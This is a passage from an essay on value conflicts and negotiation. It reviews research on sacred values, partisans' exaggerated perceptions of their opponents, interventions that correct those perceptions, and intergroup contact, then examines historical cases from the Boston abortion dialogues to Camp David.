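The assumption of mirrored priorities may not explain the missed trades. Harinck, De Dreu and Van Vianen found in *The impact of conflict issues on fixed-pie perceptions* (2000) that people who negotiated about interests held this assumption more strongly, yet reached better joint outcomes. People in value disputes may know that the other side cares more about something else, but think it wrong to bargain with their principles. If so, telling them more about each other's priorities will not help much.

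Understanding an opponent's values might even make a conflict harder to resolve, as the conflict theorists expect. Illes suggests that people usually expect others to share their values because they think those values are correct, and that they become more preoccupied with their own position when they find out that an opponent doesn't share them. Mediators receive contradictory advice. One Dutch handbook tells them to encourage the parties to explain their different values, while Kouzakova and colleagues recommend moving the conversation from values to interests. In a quarrel about the environment, for example, a mediator could ask whether the parties really disagree about budgets. Illes points out that the handbook's technique is untested in value conflicts, so nobody can yet say that it fails.

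The experimental support for the second technique also has a weakness. Students who are told that a disagreement is about values may not care much about those values, and can easily think of the same dispute as one about budgets. Someone who has fought for a forest for twenty years may be insulted by the suggestion that they do the same.

Other techniques don't try to change the values in dispute. People become more open to an opponent's beliefs after affirming their own worth in an unrelated area, such as a skill. Naming good qualities in the opponent also improves how people handle a conflict. When a dispute involves both values and resources, the parties can discuss their values in a workshop before they bargain over the resources. Sunstein's advice to move from abstractions to particulars is similar, though he was writing about judges and legislators.

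### Paying people to give up what they hold sacred

In 2007, the psychologist Jeremy Ginges and colleagues published experiments on values that participants already held, rather than values assigned by researchers. They asked Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, Palestinian refugees, and Palestinian students who supported Hamas about hypothetical peace deals. Each deal required the participants' own side to give up something many of them considered sacred, such as land or the refugees' right to return. Some people were offered only peace in return. For others, the deal added a material benefit, such as economic aid. In a third version, the other side also gave up something sacred to it.

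Among people who believed the issue could not be traded for anything, the aid increased anger and support for violence. If they had weighed the deal as economists usually assume, the aid would have made it more attractive, or at worst made no difference. A concession by the other side on its own sacred values reduced both anger and support for violence, even though it brought no material benefit.

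According to Program on Negotiation's *Value Conflict*, the settlers responded to Hamas accepting Israel's right to exist, the refugees to Israel giving up its claim to the West Bank, and the students to an official Israeli apology for Palestinian suffering. The article reports that all three groups then became willing to negotiate. That is a strong conclusion to draw from reactions to imaginary deals, since none of these people had to leave a home, and a settler who is less angry about a proposal might still vote against it.

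Calling such concessions symbolic can also make them sound easy. An apology costs no money, but it may require a government to say that its own side did wrong, which its supporters may consider a betrayal. The refugees' example was not purely symbolic, since the West Bank is a large piece of land. Each side may want the very concession that the other has sworn never to make, and both may refuse to go first.

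### What this means for utility functions

In the land and water example from an earlier section, we scored each issue separately and added up the points. Suppose we score a settler's values the same way, with peace worth 40 points and the land worth 50. Giving up the land for peace would then leave the settler 10 points worse off than the fallback. Adding aid worth 15 points would turn this loss into a gain of 5, and the settler would accept.

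Ginges's results suggest that, for some people, the aid has the opposite effect. One way to represent this is that adding aid makes giving up land look like a sale rather than a sacrifice for peace. If taking part in a sale subtracts 30 points from the settler's result, the aid changes that result from −10 to −25. An apology worth 20 points would change it from −10 to +10.

A utility function can therefore describe such a person, but it has to assign a value to each whole deal instead of adding up the values of its parts, which makes it much harder to calculate which trades would help. In the river example, a payment from A made an agreement possible when no division of land and water could. If B regarded the river as sacred, the same payment could make an agreement less likely, and a mediator who knew only how B ranked land, water and money separately would not predict this.

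Another possible explanation is that people compare deals by the sacred value first and consider money only to break ties. This would explain why adding money doesn't make a deal more acceptable, but not why it makes the deal less acceptable. It also implies that someone who ranks land above money would refuse any amount of money that came with even a one-in-a-billion extra risk of losing the land, and hardly anyone behaves that way. The response to symbolic concessions also suggests that people will weigh one sacred value against another, though they refuse to weigh either against cash.

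### Protected values that bend

People have an incentive to exaggerate how sacred an issue is, because an opponent who believes them will stop asking for concessions on it. Bazerman uses the term "pseudo-sacred" for values that people describe as non-negotiable but would trade under some conditions. The Program on Negotiation reports a study by Ann Tenbrunsel and colleagues in which negotiators with little power were more likely to compromise on a seemingly sacred issue than those with more power. The weaker negotiators had no good alternative to an agreement, so they had more to lose by refusing.

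This is evidence against taking every claim of sacredness literally, but the weaker negotiators were not necessarily bluffing. Someone with a terrible fallback may be choosing between two things they hold sacred, as when a family can keep its ancestral land only by letting its children go hungry. People may also give in under pressure and resent it for years. Counting compromises cannot distinguish these cases from bluffing, but it does show that a party's fallback affects what it will concede on moral issues as well as material ones, so a powerful party can more easily refuse to compromise its principles.

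People sometimes compromise on a value in response to different terms rather than more pressure. The Program on Negotiation gives the example of someone who firmly opposes a sibling's plan to sell their late parents' possessions, but might agree if their own share of the money went to a charity the parents had supported. In purely material terms, this person would be refusing payment for the possessions and then giving them up for nothing, so the offer makes sense only to someone who knows why the possessions matter.

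## Surveys and field experiments between opposed groups

In the fishing experiment, people who had thought about their rivals' point of view trusted them less and caught more fish. Members of political parties, religions and ethnic groups also guess at their rivals' views. Researchers can check these guesses by asking the other side, then tell people the true answer and see whether they become less hostile.

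### How wrong opponents are about each other

Lees and Cikara (2019), in *Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts*, described small political disputes to American Democrats and Republicans. In one, a party tried to make a governor from the other party disclose their taxes. Some participants read that their own party was doing this and guessed how much a member of the other party would dislike it. Others read that the other party was doing it to their side and reported how much they disliked it.

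Democrats and Republicans both overestimated the other side's hostility, and by similar amounts. In a sample matched to the American population, people would guess about 76 on a 100-point scale when the actual average was 60. In an earlier and less representative sample, they would guess about 87. The guesses were about as inaccurate when the parties were called only "Party A" and "Party B", so people seem to expect this hostility from political rivals in general. But people predicted the reaction accurately when a party did something that helped the other side.

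Lees and Cikara also studied disputes between men and women, such as whether to open a single-sex choir to everyone. Women overestimated how much men would mind. Men's guesses about women were not clearly wrong, because women did mind more than men. Lees and Cikara point out that the men may have understated their annoyance, which would make the women look more mistaken than they were. All these studies treat people's reports about themselves as accurate.

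*The general fault in our fault lines* (2021), by Kai Ruggeri and colleagues, repeated two of the experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries, using whichever group division mattered locally. The error appeared broadly across these countries, so it isn't limited to American politics.

People also exaggerate how much their opponents dislike them. Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans*, asked Democrats and Republicans how much they disliked each other and how far they saw each other as less than human. Each side thought the other was about twice as hostile as it was. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Democrats and Republicans Dislike Each Other Far Less Than Most Believe*, at least 70% of each party made this mistake. Strong liberals and strong conservatives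 exaggerated most, although they presumably follow politics more closely than most people.

Some of the errors concern simple facts. In a survey cited by *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame*, people guessed that 38% of Republicans earn more than $250,000 a year and that 32% of Democrats are gay, lesbian or bisexual. The true figures were 2.2% and 6%. Other errors concern values. *Dynamics of sociopolitical polarization and effects of misperception-correcting information* (Petherick, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Brazilians around the 2022 election between Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Bolsonaro's supporters thought that 81% of Lula's supporters wanted abortion to be legal in the first three months of pregnancy. Lula's supporters themselves guessed 60%, and the actual figure was 46%. So both sides thought their moral disagreement was much larger than it was.

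Opponents may agree without knowing it. *Illusory interparty disagreement* reports that Democrats and Republicans largely agree on which kinds of hate speech to censor first, but each side wrongly expects the other to set priorities based on its own group identity.

### What remains after the error is removed

These findings support mistake theory only up to a point. Surveys often measure feelings with a "thermometer" that runs from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). *Why partisans feel hated* (Lees, Cikara and Druckman, 2024) puts American partisans' actual warmth towards the other party at only about 18 to 22. In Brazil before the election, supporters of the two candidates gave their own side an average of 72 and the other side 17. People who learn that their opponents hate them less than they thought will still find that those opponents dislike them.

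Opponents also treat each other worse when money is at stake. For *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* (2026), Fetchenhauer, Graczyk and colleagues ran two games with American voters shortly before the 2024 election. In both, the first player could keep $2.50 or send it to a second player, who then decided whether the first got back $3.75 or nothing. In the trust game, the second player earned $3.75 by sharing and $11 by leaving the first with nothing. In the nastiness game, the second player got $2.50 either way, so leaving the first with nothing served only to hurt that player. The researchers paid one in ten participants according to a decision that participant had made.

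| Game and partner | Share of partners people expected to give money back | Share who did |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, own party | 49% | 67% |
| Trust game, opposing party | 25% | 47% |
| Nastiness game, own party | 68% | 92% |
| Nastiness game, opposing party | 36% | 66% |

People were right to expect worse treatment from opponents than from their own side, but they greatly overestimated how badly opponents would behave. They also underestimated how well their own side would behave, so part of the error is a low opinion of people in general.

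Sending the $2.50 loses money on average unless at least two thirds of partners give some back. In the trust game, only 46.5% of opponents did, for an average return of $1.74 (0.465 × $3.75), so a first player who cared only about money was right to keep it. In the nastiness game, the average return was about $2.48, almost exactly what the sender gave up. Players expected only $1.36, so with accurate beliefs they would have expected to roughly break even instead of losing money. Whether accurate beliefs lead to cooperation therefore depends on how much the other side gains by betraying trust.

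Some players were also hostile on principle. In the nastiness game, 46% of players who left an opponent with nothing chose the strongest available answer when asked whether they ought to do this. Players felt much more obliged to share with a stranger whose politics they didn't know than with an opponent.

A study described by Rea in *Overcoming differences could depend on these values* suggests that this sense of being right may itself depend on a false belief. Nichole Argo, Nadine Obeid and Jeremy Ginges asked 376 students in Lebanon how comfortable they would be living near and socialising with members of other religious groups. Their comfort depended on how much they thought the other group cared about fairness and about not harming people. Differences over God, purity or obedience to authority seemed to matter much less. A survey of 100 Arabs and Berbers in Morocco gave the same result.

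If people avoid groups they think are unfair, and underestimate how fairly those groups behave, correcting the mistake could do a lot of good. But the causation may also run the other way, with a quarrel over policy leading each side to think the other unfair. In that case, correcting the impression would leave the quarrel in place. When Argo and her colleagues asked 362 New Yorkers about abortion and same-sex marriage, people who wanted to change the current policy saw a larger gap between themselves and their opponents in fairness and care.

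### Correcting the error

Lees and Cikara told some participants how the other party had actually reacted. This made them agree less, by about 4 points out of 100, that the other party was obstructing the process on purpose. The effect was largest among the people who had been most wrong. A week later, the researchers found no remaining effect, but 27% of participants had dropped out, so the study might have missed a small one.

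The most encouraging results concern violence. In *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence*, Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022) found that people overestimated the other party's support for violence, or willingness to use it, by 245% to 442%. If the true level were 10 on a 100-point scale, people would have guessed about 35 to 54. Learning the true level reduced people's own support for violence by 34% in one experiment and their willingness to take part in it by 44% in another. The second group was still less willing about a month later.

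The absolute changes were small because few people supported violence to begin with. A 34% fall from a level of 10, for example, is 3.4 points. Participants weren't paid for accurate guesses, and people guess better when they are, so some of the error was probably careless answering. The outcome also measured only what people said about violence, and very few of them would ever have committed any.

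The correction did not make Mernyk's participants like their opponents more. This suggests that support for violence depends partly on a judgment about the other side's intentions that has little to do with affection. Someone who thinks the other side is preparing to attack may want to be ready, and may relax on learning that it isn't. Correcting such beliefs seems to have a similar effect in more dangerous places than the United States. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes two studies in which the large majority of Jews and Arabs opposed violence, but each group greatly underestimated the other's opposition. When Jewish and Arab citizens learned the truth, their own opposition to violence increased.

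Corrections have proved less reliable in later work. *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (Druckman, 2023) reports an experiment in which the correction stopped working when people also received a message that cast doubt on it or told a conflicting story. Outside experiments, people nearly always receive such messages, since politicians and broadcasters gain from making the other side look dangerous.

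Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, give three reasons to doubt that correcting people's beliefs about the other party reduces hostility. They followed 9,810 people over time and found that these beliefs changed so much that the effect of a correction would usually be lost within a month. They reviewed 67 statistical tests from earlier studies and judged the evidence for corrections weak. Then they changed what 2,846 people believed about their opponents' backgrounds, policies and respect for democracy, and found no consistent effect on dislike or on support for violence or undemocratic practices. They gave some people false figures that made the other party look worse than those people had thought, and the people believed the figures but became no more hostile.

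That last result counts against both theories. If false beliefs about opponents caused the hostility, making those beliefs worse should have increased it. If learning how bad the other side really is makes people fight harder, it should have done so here. Perhaps people dislike the other party first and then believe whatever fits that dislike.

The Brazilian study is newer than this criticism and found clearer effects. People who learned how many supporters of each candidate wanted legal abortion rated their opponents about 6 points warmer, which narrowed the gap between the two sides by 6.7 points, from about 55. A correction about deforestation narrowed the gap by 4.3 points, and corrections about university quotas had no reliable effect. For comparison, the gap shrank by about 4.5 points after the election without any correction. Petherick and colleagues measured the effects only within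 the same survey, so they could not tell how long the effects lasted.

Their study also measured people's own policy views. After learning that most people on their own side opposed legal abortion, Lula's supporters became slightly less favourable to it themselves, bringing the two sides a little closer. Learning what others value can therefore change a person's own values, though here the reason seems to be conformity rather than a better argument. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes related work by You and Lee, who found that partisans exaggerate how much their own side hates the opposition. In their data, this belief explained about eight times as much of the variation in people's hostility as their belief about how much the opposition hated them. In a pilot experiment, correcting it reduced both hostility and support for violence. Researchers who study only whether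 people understand their opponents may be overlooking a more important misunderstanding of their own side.

### Comparing many remedies at once

Most of these studies tested a single remedy, and their questions and samples differed. Jan Voelkel, Robb Willer and colleagues instead invited academics and campaigners to propose short treatments, received 252 ideas, and tested the best 25 on more than 32,000 Americans. Twenty-three of the treatments reduced dislike of the other party, by up to about 10 points on a 101-point scale. Only six reduced support for undemocratic practices, by at most about 6 points, and only five reduced support for violence, by at most about 3 points.

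Different treatments did best on different measures. Dislike fell most when people saw sympathetic individuals from the other side. Correcting false beliefs about what the other side would do to democracy was among the best ways to reduce support for undemocratic practices. This fits Mernyk's finding that people became less willing to fight without becoming fonder of their opponents.

A larger body of evidence now suggests that the effects usually don't last, although Grossmann (2023) said they did when introducing an interview with Willer in *How to reduce partisan animosity*. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), by Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood, combined results for 77 treatments from 25 published studies. On average, the treatments reduced dislike by 5.4 points on the same kind of scale, and the effect decayed within two weeks. The researchers then gave people several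 treatments in one sitting or repeated the treatments, but neither method made the effect much larger or more durable.

A five-minute video is unlikely to change a lifelong political loyalty for good. Nor do fading effects show that understanding is useless, since people may lose that understanding when they go back to their usual news. According to Olson (2025), in *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, Holliday and his colleagues still consider genuine dialogue the most effective remedy, though hard to provide on a large scale.

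### Hearing from the other side directly

Opponents usually learn about each other from sources such as the other side's publications, rather than from researchers' corrections. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Democratic and Republican Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative in their policy views. The most cautious estimate of the change was 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, and the estimate for people who read everything was 0.6. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but this could have been due to chance.

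The best-known evidence that contact with opposing views can backfire comes from a field experiment, but other field experiments have not found the same effect. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), Ro'ee Levy offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. People who received news from the other side came to dislike the opposing party less, but their political opinions did not change. In 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News to watch CNN for a month. The viewers learned facts that Fox had covered less and moderated some of their opinions, though most of the change faded after the payments stopped.

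These results may conflict because people saw different things. Bail's account passed on messages from politicians and activists, who often write to rally their own supporters, so their messages may be a poor guide to what ordinary opponents value. News reports at least give readers some facts. The studies also measured different things, and a person can move further from a party's policies while disliking its supporters less.

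PsyPost's *Researchers identify a simple way to soften deep political divides* reports newer research by Rasul and Moore-Berg in the United States and Israel. In a survey of 2,707 Americans, people who followed more of the other side's news generally had less exaggerated beliefs about how much the other side despised them. But people who choose to follow their opponents' news were probably more open-minded already, so the survey is weaker evidence than the experiments.

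Conversation lets people ask questions, which helped Epley's couples far more than trying to imagine each other's point of view. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations* (2022), Erik Santoro and David Broockman paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls and randomly assigned their topics. Those who described their idea of a perfect day liked the other party much more afterwards, although the effect faded. Those who discussed their disagreements, such as why each supported their own party, liked it no more than before. Neither kind of conversation changed people's support for democratic norms much.

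People who describe a perfect day to each other learn almost nothing about each other's politics, so the warmth they gained cannot have come from understanding the values in dispute. The people who explained their political values to each other became neither warmer nor more hostile. This counts against the fear that an honest exchange makes things worse, at least among volunteers who talk politely for a few minutes and have nothing to negotiate.

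In The Fulcrum's *Reducing hostility with cross party conversations*, two researchers argue that political conversation helps because people discover that not everyone in the other party is an extremist, whereas the media mostly show the loudest voices on each side. In Britain, *A post-Brexit intergroup contact intervention reduces affective polarization between Leavers and Remainers* found that contact improved feelings between the two sides of the Brexit referendum, but only in the short term. A field experiment on Reddit, *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, found no significant effect on feelings towards opponents or on political trust. Its treatments were meant to change how people took part in the discussions rather than what they thought of each other, so it is weak evidence on whether better-designed conversations would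 work.

### Whether knowing someone makes people like them

In *Less Is More* (2007), Michael Norton, Jeana Frost and Dan Ariely found that people liked others less as they learned more about them, though most people expect the opposite. Students who saw a list of four, six, eight or ten traits describing a person liked that person less when the list was longer. Users of a dating website also liked their dates less after meeting them than before. The researchers propose that people assume a stranger is like them until they find a difference, and then see further differences in everything else they learn.

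Other psychologists have challenged this result. In *Familiarity Does Indeed Promote Attraction in Live Interaction* (2011), Harry Reis and colleagues had strangers talk to each other and found that people who talked more liked each other more. In *More Is Not Less* (2013), Johannes Ullrich and colleagues went back to the lists of traits and concluded that longer lists do not reduce liking. The original result is doubtful even for strangers who only read about each other, and it seems to be wrong for those who meet.

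Even if Norton's finding were right, it might not apply to enemies. Norton's explanation is that people are disappointed because they start with too good an opinion of the stranger. The surveys show that political opponents start with too bad an opinion of each other, so what they learn should more often be a pleasant surprise. The exception would be someone who has underestimated a real difference. A person who thinks a neighbour merely has odd views about a forest may well like the neighbour less after learning that the neighbour holds it sacred.

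### What people do

Most of the studies described so far measure feelings or attitudes. Few measure whether people harm each other when they have the chance, and none measures whether they keep an agreement. This matters because feelings are sometimes a poor guide to how people act.

Fetchenhauer and colleagues tested this with a beer commercial, one of the most successful treatments in Voelkel's comparison. In the commercial, pairs of strangers build a bar together, learn that they disagree about a subject like feminism or climate change, and stay to talk about it over a drink. Half of about 1,000 American voters watched the commercial before playing the nastiness game.

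| | No film | Film |
|---|---|---|
| How much people liked opponents (1 to 7) | 2.92 | 3.11 |
| Sent money to an opponent | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| Left an opponent with nothing | 28.5% | 21.9% |

Viewers of the film liked their opponents a little more but were not significantly more willing to trust them. Their conduct improved, in that fewer left an opponent with nothing. But the film did not clearly reduce the number of people who were nasty only to opponents, so it may have made viewers kinder in general. The researchers observed all this within minutes of the film.

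In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (2020), Salma Mousa studied behaviour between Muslims and Christians whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes. Many of the Christians felt that their Muslim neighbours had betrayed them. Mousa organised football leagues for Christian amateur teams that lasted about two months, and randomly assigned each team either three extra Christian players or three Muslim players.

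Christians who had played with Muslims were 26 percentage points more likely than those who had not to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize. They were also 13 points more likely to sign up for a mixed team the next season, and 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims six months later. Outside football, however, they were not clearly more likely to visit a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city, or to attend a social event with Muslims. They had learned to trust Muslim footballers, but apparently did not extend this trust to Muslims they had never met.

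The players may have been reasonable not to generalize from their teammates to strangers. A teammate's conduct over two months is good evidence about him, some evidence about other men who join mixed leagues, and weak evidence about strangers in a city that the Islamic State had recently ruled. But peace between neighbours depends largely on how they treat people they deal with regularly, and here that treatment improved and the improvement lasted.

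Matt Lowe's *Types of Contact* (2021) shows that the effect of contact between groups depends on whether people meet as teammates or opponents. He assigned young Indian men from different castes to cricket leagues, and varied both their teammates and their opponents. Men who shared a team with other castes made more friends across caste lines and favoured their own caste less. They were also better at completing deals that benefited both sides in an exercise where they could earn money by trading goods with each other. Playing against other castes, which gave the men no reason to want each other to do well, generally had the opposite effect.

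*Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?* (2018), by Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren, describes an experiment in Kaduna, a Nigerian city with a history of riots between Christians and Muslims. The researchers offered young men a 16-week computer course in either mixed or single-religion classes. Prejudice did not change in the mixed classes. But when the men later divided money between other people, those from mixed classes discriminated less against the other religion than those from single-religion classes did. This difference arose mostly because men in the single-religion classes discriminated more than men who had taken no course, so the mixed classes had done little to improve relations between the two religions.

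## Records of real negotiations and dialogues

Diplomats and campaigners have more to negotiate than football teammates and classmates do, and some have left records of what they knew about their opponents and what they agreed to. In four well-documented cases, from Boston, Paris, New York and Camp David, understanding often occurred without agreement, or agreement without understanding.

### Six women in Boston

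On 30 December 1994, John Salvi shot seven people at two abortion clinics in Brookline, Massachusetts, killing two. The state's governor and the Catholic archbishop of Boston, among others, called for leaders of the two sides of the abortion debate to talk. The Public Conversations Project, a Boston group that runs dialogues on divisive issues, invited six women, three from each side, to four private meetings. The women kept meeting for five and a half years, more than 150 hours in all, and then described the talks in the Boston Globe.

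*Talking with the Enemy* (Fowler, Gamble and colleagues, 2001) reports that the organisers hoped for mutual respect, calmer public language and a lower risk of another shooting. Nobody was looking for compromise. The women promised not to argue for their causes, which Frances Hogan, a pro-life lawyer, found hard because she never stopped hoping that the others would change their minds.

The pro-choice and pro-life women disagreed about words from the first evening. The pro-choice side would not say "unborn baby" and the pro-life side would not say "fetus", so they settled uneasily on "human fetus". Nicki Gamble, who ran Planned Parenthood in Massachusetts, never agreed to call the other side "pro-life", because she thought her own cause was pro-life too. The women also listed the phrases that made it hard for them to think clearly, such as "murderers" for one side and "products of conception"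 for the other.

Their public language also changed. A year after the shootings, a Globe reporter who knew nothing of the meetings noticed that some activists had softened their language. Hogan said on national radio that she believed abortion was killing but did not call it murder. She added that the milder tone was also better politics because it reached people who would not otherwise have listened.

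The change affected actions as well as manners. In February 1996 a Virginia clergyman who had praised Salvi's "righteous deed" planned to come to Boston to support him. The three pro-life women wrote to tell him he was not welcome, and he stayed away. They also warned Gamble when they thought someone might be in immediate physical danger.

All six women wrote that they had become firmer in their views on abortion, and that their differences reflected two world views that could not be reconciled. Laura Chasin, who helped to run the meetings, told the National Catholic Reporter that many people on the two sides have incompatible ideas of what truth is and how to find it. The women's own statements support her, since the pro-life members believed in one universal truth about human life, while the pro-choice members recognised no single truth that could settle their moral decisions. In The Christian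 Science Monitor's *‘Abortion Talks’*, Anne Fowler, an Episcopal priest, recalls that repeatedly having to explain her beliefs to people who rejected them left her more committed to her activism.

This is weak evidence that understanding never changes people's values, because the women had agreed not to try to persuade each other, and most of them led organisations that were unlikely to keep a leader who changed sides. It is better evidence about the conflict theorists' fear, because the women discovered that their aims were incompatible and kept fighting for them, but with more restraint.

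It is harder to say how much of the restraint came from the talks. Pro-life leaders already had reason to keep admirers of Salvi away, since they worried that the public would connect their cause with his crime. In WGBH's *Public Enemies, Private Friends*, Gamble says that the conversation would not have happened if nobody had died, and Fowler suspects that the pro-life women came partly out of guilt. The shootings may therefore have caused both the talks and some of the better conduct. The private warnings are the strongest sign that the meetings themselves mattered, because each side had to trust the other with the information.

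The women almost didn't finish their article. The pro-life side wanted to cite the Declaration of Independence for the claim that the right to life is inalienable. The others objected because they also cherished the document and read it as affirming liberty as well as life.

### A list of rights without the reasons

In 1947 the United Nations was preparing a declaration of human rights, and UNESCO, its new agency for education, science and culture, tried to establish the reasons for it first. The agency's director, the biologist Julian Huxley, hoped the world would come to share a single philosophy. According to The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018), his staff sent 150 to 170 questionnaires to thinkers, politicians and institutions, asking about the basis of human rights. About sixty replied, including Mahatma Gandhi. A committee in Paris then wrote a report for the UN Commission on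 Human Rights, which was drafting the declaration under Eleanor Roosevelt.

The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain introduced a selection of the replies that UNESCO published in 1949. He told of a meeting where someone expressed surprise that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The answer was that they agreed on the rights provided that no one asked them why.

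Maritain had already explained in a 1947 speech to UNESCO that a Christian and a rationalist can each think the other's justification for liberty false and still draw up common rules for action. He cared who was right, and was sure that only his own justification rested firmly on truth. He was describing what Sunstein later called an incompletely theorized agreement, but on a global scale.

The story is a poor account of how the declaration came about. Most members of the Commission had not known that UNESCO was running a survey, and in December 1947 they voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, against passing UNESCO's report on to governments. In *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares*, Pallares Yabur (2018) considers Maritain's part in the drafting marginal.

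The survey had also asked the question that nobody was supposed to ask in Maritain's story, and the answers conflicted. The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce replied that criticism had destroyed the theory behind the old declarations of natural rights, and he wanted a public international debate about principles. The British critic Herbert Read doubted that the words would mean the same thing in different countries. The anthropologist Mark Goodale later found 22 more replies in the archives, and letters from people explaining why they had refused to take part. In *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary*, Goodale concludes that the survey cannot plausibly show that human rights are universal, although some scholars had used it as proof.

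The governments did not need a common theory to adopt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Eleanor Roosevelt recalled in *The Promise of Human Rights* (Eleanor Roosevelt Papers) that the Soviet and Byelorussian delegates had no instructions from home and took little part in the first drafting meetings, though they accepted that men and women should have equal rights. The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 10 December 1948, with 48 countries in favour, none against, eight abstaining and two not voting (United Nations, *International Bill of Human Rights*, 1948). Six of the eight were communist states, and the others were South Africa and Saudi Arabia, which, according to the Malay Mail (2023), disputed the equality of men and women.

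The delegates stated their differences openly, although Maritain's story might suggest that they kept quiet about them. The minutes of the final debate, the United Nations' *183rd plenary meeting* (1948), record that Egypt's delegate objected to two articles. He objected to one because his country restricted marriage between Muslim women and men of other faiths, and to the other because he feared that a right to change one's religion would encourage missionaries. He then announced that Egypt would vote in favour. He thought it more honest to state his reservations because Egypt intended to apply what it voted for.

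Yugoslavia abstained. Its delegate complained that the text treated people as isolated individuals, gave too little room to social rights and did not protect national minorities. The delegates could therefore hear why others objected, and most still voted for the text.

Agreeing on the declaration was easier because it bound nobody. Governments did not agree on binding treaties until 1966, when they adopted two covenants, one for civil and political rights and another for economic, social and cultural rights. This division was close to the one Yugoslavia had raised in 1948.

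Critics have called the 1948 agreement on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights merely verbal, since a word like "freedom" meant different things in Washington and Moscow. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre complained that the UN gave no good reasons for its list of rights. But citizens can later use commitments against governments that signed them without conviction. Czechoslovakia abstained in 1948 but ratified both UN human rights covenants in the 1970s, and the dissidents who founded Charter 77 then quoted the covenants to their own government.

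### One resolution with two readings

The delegates in 1948 disagreed about reasons, whereas supporters of the text the UN Security Council adopted in 1967 disagreed about what it required anyone to do.

In the war of June 1967, Israel captured Sinai and the Gaza Strip from Egypt, the West Bank from Jordan and the Golan Heights from Syria. On 22 November the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242, which the British ambassador, Lord Caradon, had drafted. It called for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", and for every state in the region to be able to live in peace within "secure and recognized boundaries".

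Arab governments read this as withdrawal from all the captured land, and pointed to the preamble, which rejected the acquisition of territory by war. Israel read it as withdrawal from some of the land, to borders it could defend. The English text has neither "all" nor "the" before "territories", while the French text most naturally means "from the territories". Caradon refused requests to add "all".

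Each side knew how the other read the resolution. Delegates from India and the Soviet Union told the Council that they took it to cover all the territories, and Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, replied that Israel would go by the wording alone.

Each side could still have good reason to accept it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side values the eventual adoption of its own reading at 100, the other's reading at 0, and no resolution at 50. If each thinks it has a 60% chance of prevailing in later talks, each values the ambiguous text at 60 and accepts it. They cannot both be right about the odds, so their agreement depends on a mistake, like that of the two confident duellists. But the resolution also created a UN envoy to look for a settlement. If each side valued that at 15, the text would be worth 65 to each even if they agreed that their chances were equal, and both would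 accept it without either being mistaken.

In February 1971 the envoy, a Swedish diplomat named Gunnar Jarring, tried to replace the ambiguity with exact commitments. He asked Egypt to make peace with Israel, and Israel to withdraw from Sinai to the old border. Egypt agreed, with conditions. Israel answered that it would not return to its lines from before the 1967 war, and Jarring's mission stalled. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973.

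A clear version of Resolution 242 would probably have failed, so it would be unfair to blame the war on Caradon's drafting. Israel would have rejected a call to withdraw from "all" the occupied territories, and the Arab states would have rejected "some". But the ambiguity also did harm, because each side could sincerely read the legal text in its own favour. In Loewenstein and Moore's study, bargainers moved further apart when they shared information that was open to several interpretations.

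The difference from the declaration of 1948 matters in practice because parties who accept the same obligations for different reasons still act alike, while parties who interpret the obligations differently do not. Diplomats who leave the obligations themselves open therefore leave part of the bargaining to be finished later.

### Sinai at Camp David

Egypt and Israel reached an agreement on Sinai in September 1978, when the American president, Jimmy Carter, hosted Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, at Camp David for thirteen days. The best-known account is in the negotiation manual *Getting to Yes*. Every proposed border across Sinai required a concession of land that one side refused to make. But Egypt wanted sovereignty over land that had long been Egyptian, while Israel wanted security and feared Egyptian tanks on its border. They therefore agreed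 that Egypt would get back all of Sinai and keep large parts of it demilitarised.

The account describes the basic trade correctly but is misleading about what the summit added. Roger Fisher, who co-wrote the book, had a stake in the story because he took part in the drafting, according to LitCharts' study guide to *Getting to Yes*. The trade was also familiar before the summit. Agreements in 1974 and 1975 had already set up buffer zones and limits on forces in Sinai. In December 1977 Begin had offered to recognise Egyptian sovereignty there, with much of the peninsula demilitarised, if Israel could keep its settlements and airfields.

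The remaining dispute was therefore harder to resolve than a misunderstanding about interests. The U.S. State Department's *Draft Summary of Meetings* lists settlements and a Sinai airbase among the subjects American officials discussed with Israeli ministers. Begin had promised never to dismantle the settlements, and avoided breaking his promise by leaving the decision to parliament, which voted 84 to 19 to accept the accords and remove the settlements. The United States promised to help build two new air bases in Israel, and in 1979 Congress approved special aid of about $3 billion for Israel and $1.8 billion for Egypt, mostly in loans. In Fey and Ramsay's model, a rich third party could prevent a war by adding to the prize, and the United States did something similar here.

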